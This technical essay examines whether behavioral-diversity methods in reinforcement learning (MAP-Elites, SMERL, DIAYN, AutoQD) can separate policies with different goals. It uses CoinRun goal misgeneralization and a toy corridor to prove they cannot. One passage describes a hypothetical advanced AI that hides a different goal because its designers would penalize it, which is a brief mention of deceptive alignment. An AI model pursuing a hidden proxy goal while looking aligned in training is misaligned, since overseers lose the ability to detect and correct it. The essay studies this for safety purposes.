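# Limits of behavioral diversity for telling apart policies with different goals

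## Policies, goals and the search for diverse solutions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes to collect more of them. Most training runs end with one solution to a task. Some methods look for many solutions, so they need a rule for deciding when two solutions are different. The usual rule compares what the solutions do in the training environment, and differences of this kind are called behavioral diversity. However, two solutions can behave identically throughout training and still pursue different goals once the environment changes, so this rule can fail to tell them apart.

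### Basic terms

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent (the program that acts) observes to a probability for each action. The rule is now usually a neural network. The environment comes in many versions, called levels. For example, moving the cheese in a maze makes a different level. Training draws levels at random, with probabilities given by the training distribution. An episode is a single run through a level, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

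A reward function assigns a number to each step. The return is the sum of those numbers over a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy π in a level θ, which in simplified notation is

V(π; θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The average of this quantity over the training distribution is what ordinary training tries to maximize. Their definitions keep the reward function separate from the levels, so one can ask how the same policy in the same maze would score under a different reward.

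Training rarely produces a policy with the highest possible average return. A policy is near-optimal if its average return is within a set margin of that maximum, and any nontrivial task has a great many near-optimal policies. There can be several even when the margin is zero. For example, a maze may have two equally short routes to the cheese.

### Why researchers want many solutions

A robot that has learned only one way of walking will struggle to walk if a leg breaks. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2022), in *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients*, mention rapid adaptation to damage as one benefit of having a variety of gaits. The same reasoning applies beyond robots. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, point out that when conditions change and one policy fails, another that behaves differently might succeed.

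Designers also like to have a choice. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) imagine a drug company that wants to know how a molecule's performance varies with its size and production cost. The company needs a table of the best molecule at each size and cost, because a single best molecule would not show this variation. Mouret and Clune also found, in experiments they call preliminary, that a search that keeps many alternatives tends to find a better overall solution, because a good solution of one type sometimes descends from a solution of a very different type.

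Safety researchers have their own reason to be interested in alternative policies. A training run produces one of many policies that would have scored about as well, and which one it produces depends partly on chance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, describes two settings of a network's parameters that both perform well in training but behave differently in a later test. Which setting a run reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the starting parameters. Examining only the resulting policy does not show what else the same training could have produced. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to much more advanced AI. It compares a system that does what its designers intend with one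 that has some other goal but knows the designers would penalize it for acting on that goal. Both would behave alike during training, so training could produce either.

### How a search for diversity works

The methods all combine a requirement on performance with a measure of difference between policies. The strictest version requires every policy in the collection to be near-optimal, and the search then makes the policies as different as it can. The measure of difference varies by method. SMERL, one of the algorithms that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use for comparison, trains a single policy to perform several numbered skills and gives it extra reward when a second network can tell the skills apart. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compare policies by how often each one visits each combination of state and action. Both measures are based on the trajectories that the policies produce in the environments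 where they run.

Of the families of methods, quality-diversity search tracks behavior most explicitly. It summarizes each policy by a behavior descriptor, a short vector of numbers computed from trajectories. A grid divides the possible descriptor values into cells, and the search tries to fill each cell with the best policy it can find. For a two-legged robot, the descriptor might record the pattern of foot contacts, which separates walking from hopping. For a simulated walking robot that had to get around an obstacle, Lim and colleagues used the robot's position on the floor at the end of the episode.

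MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, does this with a simple loop. Applied to the walking robot, it runs as follows.

1. Generate a batch of random policies, run each one, and file it in the cell where the robot ended up. If several land in the same cell, keep the one with the highest return.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy the policy in it, and alter the copy slightly at random.
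3. Run the altered policy. Record its return and its descriptor.
4. If the cell for that descriptor is empty, store the new policy there. If the cell already has an occupant, the new policy replaces it only when its return is higher. Otherwise discard the new policy.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the archive holds a policy that takes the robot to the north-east corner with a return of 180. An altered copy that ends in the same corner with a return of 210 replaces it. Another copy ends to the west with a return of 40, and the archive keeps it because that cell was empty. This kind of search therefore requires a policy to perform well only relative to others in its cell, and a user who wants only policies that solve the task well has to discard the weak ones afterwards.

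Mouret and Clune note that the algorithm may leave some cells empty, either because no solution could fill them or because the search failed to find one. They also note that a great many solutions, perhaps infinitely many, can map to the same cell, though the archive keeps only one per cell.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its reward by reaching a coin, which in the ordinary version is always at the far right end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used the game to study what an agent learns under those conditions. The experiment is usually dated 2022, when the group published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning under the term goal misgeneralization.

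They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right end. Then they ran it on newly generated levels with the coin at a random, reachable spot. The agent still moved through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the right end, and picked up the coin only when it happened to run into it. Recordings of an agent trained the same way, on the page *coinrun videos*, show it dodging monsters and obstacles as before until the episode times out with zero reward.

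Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a failure of capability, such as when Shah, Varma and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, so its behavior gave no evidence about its goals.

A bare score can hide how complete the failure is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. That looks like partial success until one sees their baseline, a crude policy that does nothing but cycle at random through three rightward moves. It got the coin 55.50 percent of the time, simply because the coin often lies on the way. The remaining 3.63 points could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at not dying. In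 one level the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin sits in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Koch and colleagues, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable.)

To test how much variety in training would prevent this, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of cases. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and found that these failures became rarer as the share rose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the 2 percent condition as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in that game. In an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the DeepMind team similarly reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to seek coins anywhere in the level.

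The two percent figure comes from CoinRun, however, and later evidence suggests it is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied the share of informative levels from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. Under standard training, goal misgeneralization persisted until that share reached about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third.

### Proxy goals and distinguishing levels

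In CoinRun, "reach the right end" is a proxy goal, which is a goal that rewards nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but quite different behavior in some other situations. Nothing in the training levels penalizes a policy for trying to reach the right end.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely by sorting levels into two kinds. For a given intended goal and proxy, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return under the intended goal by more than some constant C. The definition requires only one such policy because, as the CoinRun scores illustrate, a policy that heads for the right end may still pick up a coin on its path, so moving the coin does not penalize every such policy in every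 level.

The classification always concerns a pair of goals, and a level that distinguishes one pair may not distinguish another. By moving the coin, Koch and colleagues had shown that their agent was not pursuing it, but the agent's behavior was still consistent with both "go to the wall at the end" and "keep moving right". They then made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, meanwhile gave its highest values to positions at the wall. At least three goals therefore fit the original training levels (reaching the coin, reaching the wall, and moving right), and telling them apart took two separate changes to the game.

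Goal-level enumeration means listing such goals with a policy for each, which differs from listing the routes to one goal. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Their algorithm, which is proprietary and not fully described, compared images from training with unrewarded images from 50 levels where the coin had moved. It produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin. After a person chose between them, an agent trained on the coin candidate got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. This is a real gain, but the test covered only one game and two candidates, and the algorithm had access to images of the changed levels.

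### Two meanings of "goal"

All of this treats a policy's goal as the reward function that best accounts for its choices across environments. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when this helps predict its behavior, without assuming that the network explicitly represents the goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues also require no internal representation. Other researchers use "goal" to mean something represented inside the network, such as an objective it uses to search for a good action. Researchers disagree about which sense is right for safety work.

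Quality-diversity search can fail to keep policies with different goals, even when "goal" is meant only in the behavioral sense. Suppose two CoinRun policies, one that goes for the coin and one that goes for the right end, make identical moves in every training level. They finish in the same places, so they have the same descriptor and MAP-Elites assigns them to the same cell. Their returns are also equal, and a new policy needs a higher return to replace the stored one, so the archive keeps only the policy that the search found first. A finer grid would not help, because the descriptors are identical. To separate the two policies, a diversity measure would need information beyond their training behavior.

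## Why measurements taken in training cannot separate two goals

MAP-Elites puts the two CoinRun policies in one cell because it compares them by a short descriptor. A brief argument shows that even a richer measure of behavior cannot tell them apart if it depends only on what policies do in training.

### The proposition and its proof

When a policy π runs on levels from the training distribution, it produces some trajectories more often than others. Write P(π) for this probability distribution over trajectories. Many diversity measures have the form

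D(π₁, π₂) = d(P(π₁), P(π₂)),

where d is a way of comparing two distributions that gives zero when they are equal.

If policies A and B have the same trajectory distribution in training, then D(A, B) = 0, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

Proof: since P(A) = P(B), D(A, B) = d(P(A), P(A)) = 0.

This would be an empty result if different policies always had different trajectory distributions, but they need not. The probability of a trajectory that starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, moves to state s₁ and so on is

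P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The policy affects this product only through the factors π(a | s) for states in the trajectory. If A and B choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that training can produce, every trajectory has the same product under A as under B. The two policies can differ by any amount in all other states.

Trained networks usually give every action some small probability, so within a level an agent will eventually stray into every state it can reach. However, no sequence of moves will put the coin at the left of a CoinRun level if the program that generates the levels never puts it there.

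Armstrong and colleagues include the same situation in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The definition requires that in training the agent behave approximately like a maximizer of the intended reward and also like a maximizer of the proxy. Every case that fits it therefore nearly satisfies the proposition's premise.

One claim in the literature seems to contradict all this. AutoQD, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, compares policies by their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy gives the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

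ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

They write that under standard assumptions, in environments the agent can fully observe, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, so that the occupancy measure fully characterizes a policy. Their authority is a theorem in Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. But the theorem has a qualification, which *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) makes explicit in its formula for recovering a policy from its visit frequencies x:

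π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′) if the sum over actions a′ is above zero, and arbitrary otherwise.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates Puterman's theorem with the same proviso for unreachable states. A proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the converse fact that changing a policy only in states it never visits leaves its occupancy measure the same. The correspondence is therefore one to one only over the states the policy visits. If training reached every state, the correspondence would cover the whole policy, but there would then be no unfamiliar situations.

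### Descriptors, distances and mutual information

The proposition applies to each of the main ways of measuring behavioral diversity.

A hand-written behavior descriptor is an average of some quantity b over trajectories, desc(π) = E[b(τ)], where τ is a trajectory from P(π). Two policies with the same trajectory distribution therefore have the same descriptor. This is also true when an algorithm learns the descriptor. AutoQD turns each visited state-action pair into a long vector φ(s, a), takes a discounted average over the trajectories to get an embedding ψ, and projects it down to a few numbers with desc(π) = Mψ + c. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two embeddings approaches the true distance between the occupancy measures as the number of sampled trajectories and the length of the vectors grow. For A and B the true distance is zero, so making the embeddings more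 accurate only brings them closer together. With few samples, the descriptors of A and B will differ slightly, but only because of sampling noise.

Such descriptors are now used well beyond robotics. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents built on large language models to vary along user-specified descriptors, such as planning patterns or tool sequences. Two agents that plan alike and use the same tools in the same order throughout training get the same descriptor.

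Other methods skip the descriptor and compare the trajectory distributions directly. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, define the difference between two policies as the difference between their distributions p and q, and measure it by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)].

Here x and x′ are independent trajectories from p, y and y′ are independent trajectories from q, and the kernel k is a function that scores how similar two trajectories are. When p = q, all three averages are equal, so the total is zero.

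The algorithm trains a first policy in the ordinary way, then trains each later policy to maximize its return plus α times its squared discrepancy from the most similar policy already found, with α = 1 in the experiments. If the first policy is A, then B earns no bonus because its discrepancy from A is zero. The method worked well on a navigation task with four destinations, any of which solves the task, and found the different solutions the designers had built in. Those destinations lead to visibly different paths during training, but A and B do not.

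Masood and Doshi-Velez also adapted the method to hospital records, where they could not run a new policy on patients. This version computes how probable each recorded trajectory would be under each policy and compares the resulting lists of probabilities. The records come from clinicians' decisions, so they can contain states that a learned policy would never reach. The proposition as stated does not cover those states, but a slightly wider proposition does. If two policies choose alike in every recorded state, their lists are identical.

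A third approach asks how well an observer could guess which policy is running. Give each policy a label Z, choose a label at random for each episode, and let S be the states the agent visits. The mutual information between them is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H(Z) is the observer's uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the states. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use this quantity to train a set of skills with no task reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(z | s) of each label from the current state. The agent running skill z then receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place. The extra reward in SMERL is of a similar kind.

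If A and B visit the same states equally often, the states carry no evidence about the label. The best discriminator then assigns each label probability ½, and the reward is log ½ − log ½ = 0. A more powerful discriminator would not help, because its score is a lower bound on an objective in which the mutual information between states and labels is zero.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared states instead of actions because an outside observer cannot see an action that has no effect. In their example, a robot arm grasps a cup, and if the cup does not move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping. The same could be said of a goal that does not affect the agent's behavior.

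### A coin in a corridor

In a toy version of CoinRun, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The coin is at the right end, except in a fraction a of levels, where it is at the left end. The state contains the positions of the agent and the coin. The only reward is 1 for reaching the coin, with no discounting. Policy A goes to the coin, and policy B always goes right.

A fair coin toss determines which of the two policies runs in each episode. An observer receives the full sequence of states and must identify which policy produced it.

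At a = 0, A and B make the same moves in every level. The mutual information is 0 bits, the observer is right half the time, and both policies earn the maximum.

Now let a = 0.01. In 99 percent of episodes the coin is on the right and the observer learns nothing. In the other 1 percent A goes left and B goes right, which settles the matter and is worth 1 bit. The mutual information is therefore

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits.

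The best possible classifier has to guess when the coin is on the right and is certain when it is on the left, so it is correct in 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 50.5 percent of episodes. Meanwhile B still earns 99 percent of the maximum return, and a search that accepts any policy within, say, 5 percent of the best would accept it. (Eysenbach and colleagues use natural logarithms, in which 0.01 bits comes to about 0.007.)

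If the state did not include the coin's position, B's arrival at the right-hand end would look the same wherever the coin was, and the mutual information would fall to about 0.005 bits.

The corridor also covers the case where the proposition's premise is only nearly true. If two policies behave differently only in levels with total probability *a*, the mutual information is at most *a* bits, and no classifier can have an accuracy above 1/2 + *a*/2. The corridor reaches both limits. The squared discrepancy of Masood and Doshi-Velez is even less sensitive, because it shrinks with the square of *a*. At *a* = 0.01, it is one ten-thousandth of its value when the coin is always on the left (*a* = 1).

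### One goal can look like many

Suppose next that the right half of the corridor splits into an upper and a lower lane of equal length, which meet again at the right-hand end. A and B both take the upper lane. Like A, a third policy, A′, goes to the coin wherever it is, but it takes the lower lane whenever it goes right.

| Pair | Goals | Mutual information at a = 0 | Mutual information at a = 0.01 | Best classifier at a = 0.01 |
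|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | different | 0 bits | 0.01 bits | 50.5 percent |
| A and A′ | the same | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 99.5 percent |

A search for two policies with high returns and high diversity will choose A and A′. At a = 0.01, this pair scores 0.98 bits higher on diversity than A and B and also has a higher average return, so the result is the same however the two measures are weighted. With a hundred lanes instead of two, a search could collect a hundred policies and score about 6.6 bits, yet every policy would have the coin as its goal.

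The measure can score policies with different goals as similar and policies with the same goal as very different, so a large diversity score is weak evidence of how many goals a collection contains.

Researchers who work on diversity have noticed part of this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable but not meaningfully different, and they train each skill to act as randomly as possible to push the skills apart. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) uses a small grid in which two policies move along the diagonal and a third along the boundary. People would call the two diagonal paths similar, but measures based on actions can fail to reflect this, and a search that maximizes such a measure can return policies that look alike. To address this, the paper accounts for how far apart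 the visited states are. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) finds a related fault in mutual information, which gives the same score to two sets of skills even though one explores much better.

These repairs make the scores agree better with human judgment about which behaviors are alike. But the repaired scores still compare the states that policies visit, so they would give A and B a distance of zero when a = 0.

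A search for diverse policies can also miss a goal that leads to different behavior in training, even though the diversity measure could have detected it. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that skills learned by maximizing mutual information do not, in general, include every policy that is optimal for some reward function.

### What an archive does with A and B

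Quality-diversity search adds a rule about which policies to keep, and this changes the outcome when a is small but not zero. In the undivided corridor, positions run from −1 at the left end to +1 at the right end, and the descriptor is the average position at the end of an episode. At a = 0.01, A's descriptor is 0.98 and B's is 1. With eight cells of width 0.25, both fall in the rightmost cell.

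If the search measures returns exactly, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99. The cell keeps the policy with the higher return, so A ends up in the archive whichever policy the search finds first. That is the right result for a user who wants the best policy of each type, but a user who wants to know which goals fit the training data will find no trace of B in the archive.

In practice, a search estimates returns from a limited number of episodes. With 20 episodes, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them has a left-hand coin and B gets a perfect score. If B came first, A can only equal that score, so the search discards A and keeps B in the archive, even though B ignores the coin.

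Smaller cells could help here if a is above zero. Mouret and Clune describe a variant that starts with large cells and subdivides them during the search. With enough episodes and cells of width 0.01, this variant would keep both policies.

Learned descriptors may make the two goals even harder to separate when the corridor has lanes. AutoQD bases its few descriptor dimensions on the directions in which the policies in the archive vary most, with more weight on policies with high returns. The choice of lane affects nearly every episode, while the response to a left-hand coin affects one in a hundred, so the projection would probably preserve differences in lane choice and lose differences in how policies respond to the coin.

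### Examining whole trajectories

Simple scores cause a similar problem in evaluating AI agents. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that success rates don't show how an agent succeeds. In one of their examples, two agents working on a bug both pass all the tests, one by hard-coding answers to the failing cases and the other by repairing the underlying fault.

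Let M be a metric, such as task success, and let φ be a property of policies, such as robustness or alignment with some set of values. They define M as failing to identify φ if there are two policies A and B with M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B). They propose adding a behavioral test T, computed from the agent's trajectories, that gives different results whenever φ differs.

This works for the bug fixers because their edits visibly differ. Now let φ be a policy's goal, and let T be computed from training trajectories in the corridor at a = 0. A and B have different goals, yet T(A) = T(B), so T fails to identify the goal in the same sense that Cherep and colleagues say a success rate fails to identify a strategy. Full trajectories give the evaluator much more information than scores do, but none of it helps distinguish A from B.

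This is not an objection to their position as a whole, because the formal definition leaves open which environments the trajectories come from. Elsewhere in the paper, they call for environments in which an experimenter can vary one detail at a time and watch how behavior changes. They say such an environment is needed to study their example systematically, a shopping assistant that may or may not have understood what the user wants. If one of the variations put the coin on the left, T would separate A from B.

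### Agreement between training runs

The argument also applies when a measure is used to show that policies are alike. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a practical complaint. Independent runs of the same algorithm on the same task often produce policies that behave differently, which makes debugging, reward design and safety validation unreliable. They define the inconsistency of an algorithm as

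V = E[ D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)) ],

where πᵢ and πⱼ come from two independent runs, D measures how far apart their action probabilities are, and the state s comes from the mix of states that the algorithm's own policies visit.

Their method, QED, trains two critics to estimate future reward and makes the policy act more randomly wherever the critics disagree. They tested it on 18 simulated control tasks with 10 runs per method, and measured agreement on 20 episodes from each trained policy. QED reduced the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100, with little loss of return when they tuned it well. In videos of a running robot, ordinary training produced three different gaits in three runs, while all three QED runs began with the same wide jump.

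The definition does not imply that such runs have also learned the same goal, or that checking one of them is as good as checking them all. Suppose ten runs in the corridor at a = 0 produce five copies of A and five of B. The policies visit only states with the coin on the right and agree in all of those states, so V is zero. Hussing and colleagues state that their notion requires policies to be close only in the states the policies themselves will visit. This is enough to make repeated runs of an experiment comparable, which is their purpose.

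The choice of D starts to matter at a = 0.01. Hussing and colleagues use a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. If A is nearly certain to go left and B is nearly certain to go right, the divergence in the few states where this happens can be large enough to dominate the average. A measure with an upper limit would leave the average close to zero. But no choice of D gives a positive score for states that never occur.

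*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023), which studies teams of robots, defines the distance between two policies as an integral over all possible observations. In principle, this distance would separate A from B, but nobody can compute the integral, so the paper averages over observations from actual episodes. It also gives a second reason for doing this, that a policy may behave in an undefined way on observations it never met in training. This is a fair concern, because two policies with the same goal might well react differently to nonsensical observations. Other researchers do evaluate policies on freely chosen states, and they have to deal with this problem.

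Bettini and colleagues also provide a case in which low diversity and shared goals go together. They trained four agents to navigate to assigned targets and varied how many agents had the same target. Agents with the same target learned the same policy, and the diversity score approached zero when all four had the same target. But the experimenters had assigned the targets, and agents with different targets moved differently during training. A shared goal can produce similar behavior, but the corridor example shows that we cannot safely infer a shared goal from similar behavior.

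### What the argument leaves open

According to the proposition, if training produces both an A and a B, comparing their training behavior will not reveal that it produced both. The proposition does not cover how often training produces such a pair, or which of the two is more likely.

Policies like B do occur. In their maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored trained policies with a proxy reward that was never used in training, to check whether the policies that did badly in distinguishing levels were simply incompetent. Except when the training distribution contained no non-distinguishing levels, the policies did well in those levels, and the scores indicated that the failures came mainly from pursuing the proxy.

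How likely a given goal is depends on things other than the measured behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun paper, treat the attribution of a goal as a problem of probability:

probability of goal R given trajectory τ ∝ probability of τ given R × prior probability of R.

If each training trajectory is equally likely under two goals, observing more trajectories does not change the ratio of the goals' probabilities. Any reason to favor one goal has to come from the prior, meaning knowledge of what this kind of network and training method tends to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent reward. They also say that a proxy is necessary for goal misgeneralization but does not guarantee it.

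In each of their experiments, the misdirected behavior was consistent across several random seeds. Repeating the training produced more policies like B rather than a mixture of goals, so a search that only collected their runs would have had no policy like A to lose.

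## The case for diversity inside the training environment

To tell A from B, we need a level where they act differently, and somebody has to think of that level and build it. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons not to depend on designers for this. Designers who train on varied environments must specify every kind of variation by hand, and the policy may still generalize poorly along any dimension they left out. Some real-world systems can't be varied at all. Designers can instead train against an adversary that disturbs the agent, but this can be brittle and too pessimistic about the conditions the agent will meet.

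Kumar and colleagues propose learning several ways to do the task in the one environment available. Someone who often walks through a forest remembers many paths, including some slow ones, and can switch when a fallen tree blocks the usual path. The walker didn't need to practice with blocked paths or guess which one would be blocked. The main attraction of the approach is that it can help with changes nobody foresaw.

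### How SMERL works

SMERL, the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues built on this idea, gives its network a label z along with the state, and each label produces a different policy π_z. Ideally, the resulting set of policies Π would solve

max over Π of [ min over test environments M′ of ( max over π in Π of R_M′(π) ) ],

where R_M′(π) is the return of π in M′. In words, even in the least favorable test environment, the best policy in the set should do as well as possible.

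The test environments are not available during training, so SMERL solves a substitute problem in the training environment M:

maximize I(τ; z), subject to R_M(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every z.

Here I(τ; z) is the mutual information between trajectories and labels, R* is the best possible return in training, and ε is the near-optimality margin. Information about whole trajectories is hard to estimate, so the algorithm uses the discriminator reward of Eysenbach and colleagues, which depends on single states. The reward at each step is

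r(s, a) + α · 1[R_M(π_z) ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z | s) − log p(z)).

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A policy always learns from the task reward, but it earns a bonus for visiting states that reveal its label only while its return is above the margin. Since R* is unknown, Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and use its return as an estimate. In the main experiments, they set ε to 10 percent of that return and α to 10.

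In a new environment, SMERL runs each policy for one episode and keeps the policy with the highest return. Five policies therefore need five trial episodes and no further training. However, someone must be able to measure the reward there.

### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to reach a target location, while Walker and Hopper had to move forward at a target speed. For each robot, they trained five policies without disturbances and then tested them with an obstacle in the way, a force on one joint for a few time steps, or a temporary failure of some motors. They repeated this with three random seeds.

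Across all three robots and all three kinds of disturbance, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training with either one policy or five. The comparison with five ordinary policies matters because five attempts could help even without deliberate diversity. Adding the diversity bonus without the switch generally did no better than SMERL, except when Walker's motors failed and, to some degree, when Walker met an obstacle. With large disturbances, every method failed in most of the test environments.

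Results for HalfCheetah under different forces show why keeping several policies helps. The returns below are negative because the reward is minus the distance to the target, so values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 5 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 5 |
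| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 | 1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 | 3 |
| 700 | −1046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1758.8 | −913.9 | 3 |
| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 | 2 |

Policy 5 did best in training but second worst at a force of 300. At 500, policy 3 did best, although it had done worst in training. By 900, all five did badly and the choice between them hardly mattered.

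These figures come from a single seed, and the matching figures for obstacles are less favorable to diversity. Policy 5 was the best at every obstacle height and its return stayed close to its training value, so the other four policies added nothing. Kumar and colleagues had also chosen ε and α by testing HalfCheetah with an obstacle, so the method relied partly on results from a changed environment.

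*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by choosing settings from results in the undisturbed environment. Its algorithm describes each policy by its average joint positions and velocities, and pushes it away from its nearest neighbor while requiring at least 90 percent of the best return. The researchers trained ten policies to make a simulated robot stand or walk, then tested them under five kinds of disturbance with 20 seeds. In each changed environment, they ran every policy ten times, then ran the best one for 40 more episodes. The chosen policy did about as well as a single ordinary policy under small disturbances and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much return under large ones. Selection took 100 trial episodes, compared with five for SMERL, but the benefit for simulated walking seems real.

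### What the guarantee covers

Kumar and colleagues also prove a result about when SMERL's substitute problem has the same solution as the ideal one. A test environment M′ must have the same states, actions, discount factor and distribution of starting states as the training environment M. Its transitions and rewards may differ, provided that its optimal policy π*_M′ meets two conditions:

1. R_M(π*_M) − R_M(π*_M′) ≤ ε. The policy that is best in the test environment is near-optimal in training.
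2. π*_M′ has the same trajectory distribution in M as in M′.

The result also assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least as many labels as there are deterministic near-optimal policies. A maze with ten forks in a row, each with two equally short branches, has 1,024 shortest routes, so it would need at least that many labels. With five policies, the formal result does not apply to most tasks, so the practical case for SMERL depends on its experiments.

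The corridor with two lanes is a case where the guarantee helps. Suppose an obstacle blocks the upper lane after training. The best policy now takes the lower lane, which would also have earned the maximum in training. This policy never enters the upper lane, so its trajectories are the same in both environments and both conditions hold. A set with one policy for each lane will find the coin in at most two trials.

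If the lanes stay open but the coin moves to the left end, the level differs from every training level, which had the coin on the right. This change can be described in three ways, and the guarantee covers none of them.

- If the state includes the coin's position, the episode begins in a state where no training episode began. The guarantee requires the same starting states.
- If the coin's position is part of the reward function instead, the starting state can stay the same. But the new optimal policy goes left, which earns 0 in training when the maximum is 1. The first condition fails for any margin below 1.
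- If the coin starts on the right and a new transition rule moves it left at the first step, A is optimal in both environments and meets the first condition. However, A ends up at the left end in one environment and at the right end in the other, so the second condition fails.

A and B are interchangeable in the proof. For each near-optimal policy, the set must contain some policy with the same training trajectories, and B meets this requirement for A. If A is optimal in a test environment that the guarantee covers, B does equally well there, because both policies encounter only states in which they agree. A set containing B but not A could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still have no policy that collects a coin on the left.

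Kumar and colleagues expect SMERL to work only when a change is local, such as a few new obstacles, and another near-optimal path remains. The guarantee covers blocked routes of this kind, but it does not establish which of two conflicting goals a policy will pursue.

Robustness to blocked routes could even make a wrong goal more harmful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that making capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could worsen outcomes, since the system would pursue the wrong goal more capably. For example, a set with two versions of B, one for each lane, could get past an obstacle on the right and still ignore a coin on the left.

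### Can the margin bring in other goals?

A defender of training-environment diversity has a good reply. The margin ε admits policies that lose a little return, and some of these may be pursuing a different goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing levels make up a fraction *a* of training and a larger fraction β of deployment. If *a* ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best training return is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, yet falls short of the best return under the intended goal by more than βC. (C is the constant in the definition of a distinguishing level.)

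They present this as a danger, because ordinary training might stop at such a policy. A diversity search could turn it into an advantage. In the corridor at *a* = 0.01, a 5 percent margin admits both A and B. A search that keeps both needs only one trial of each with the coin on the left to pick A, even though the guarantee doesn't cover those trials.

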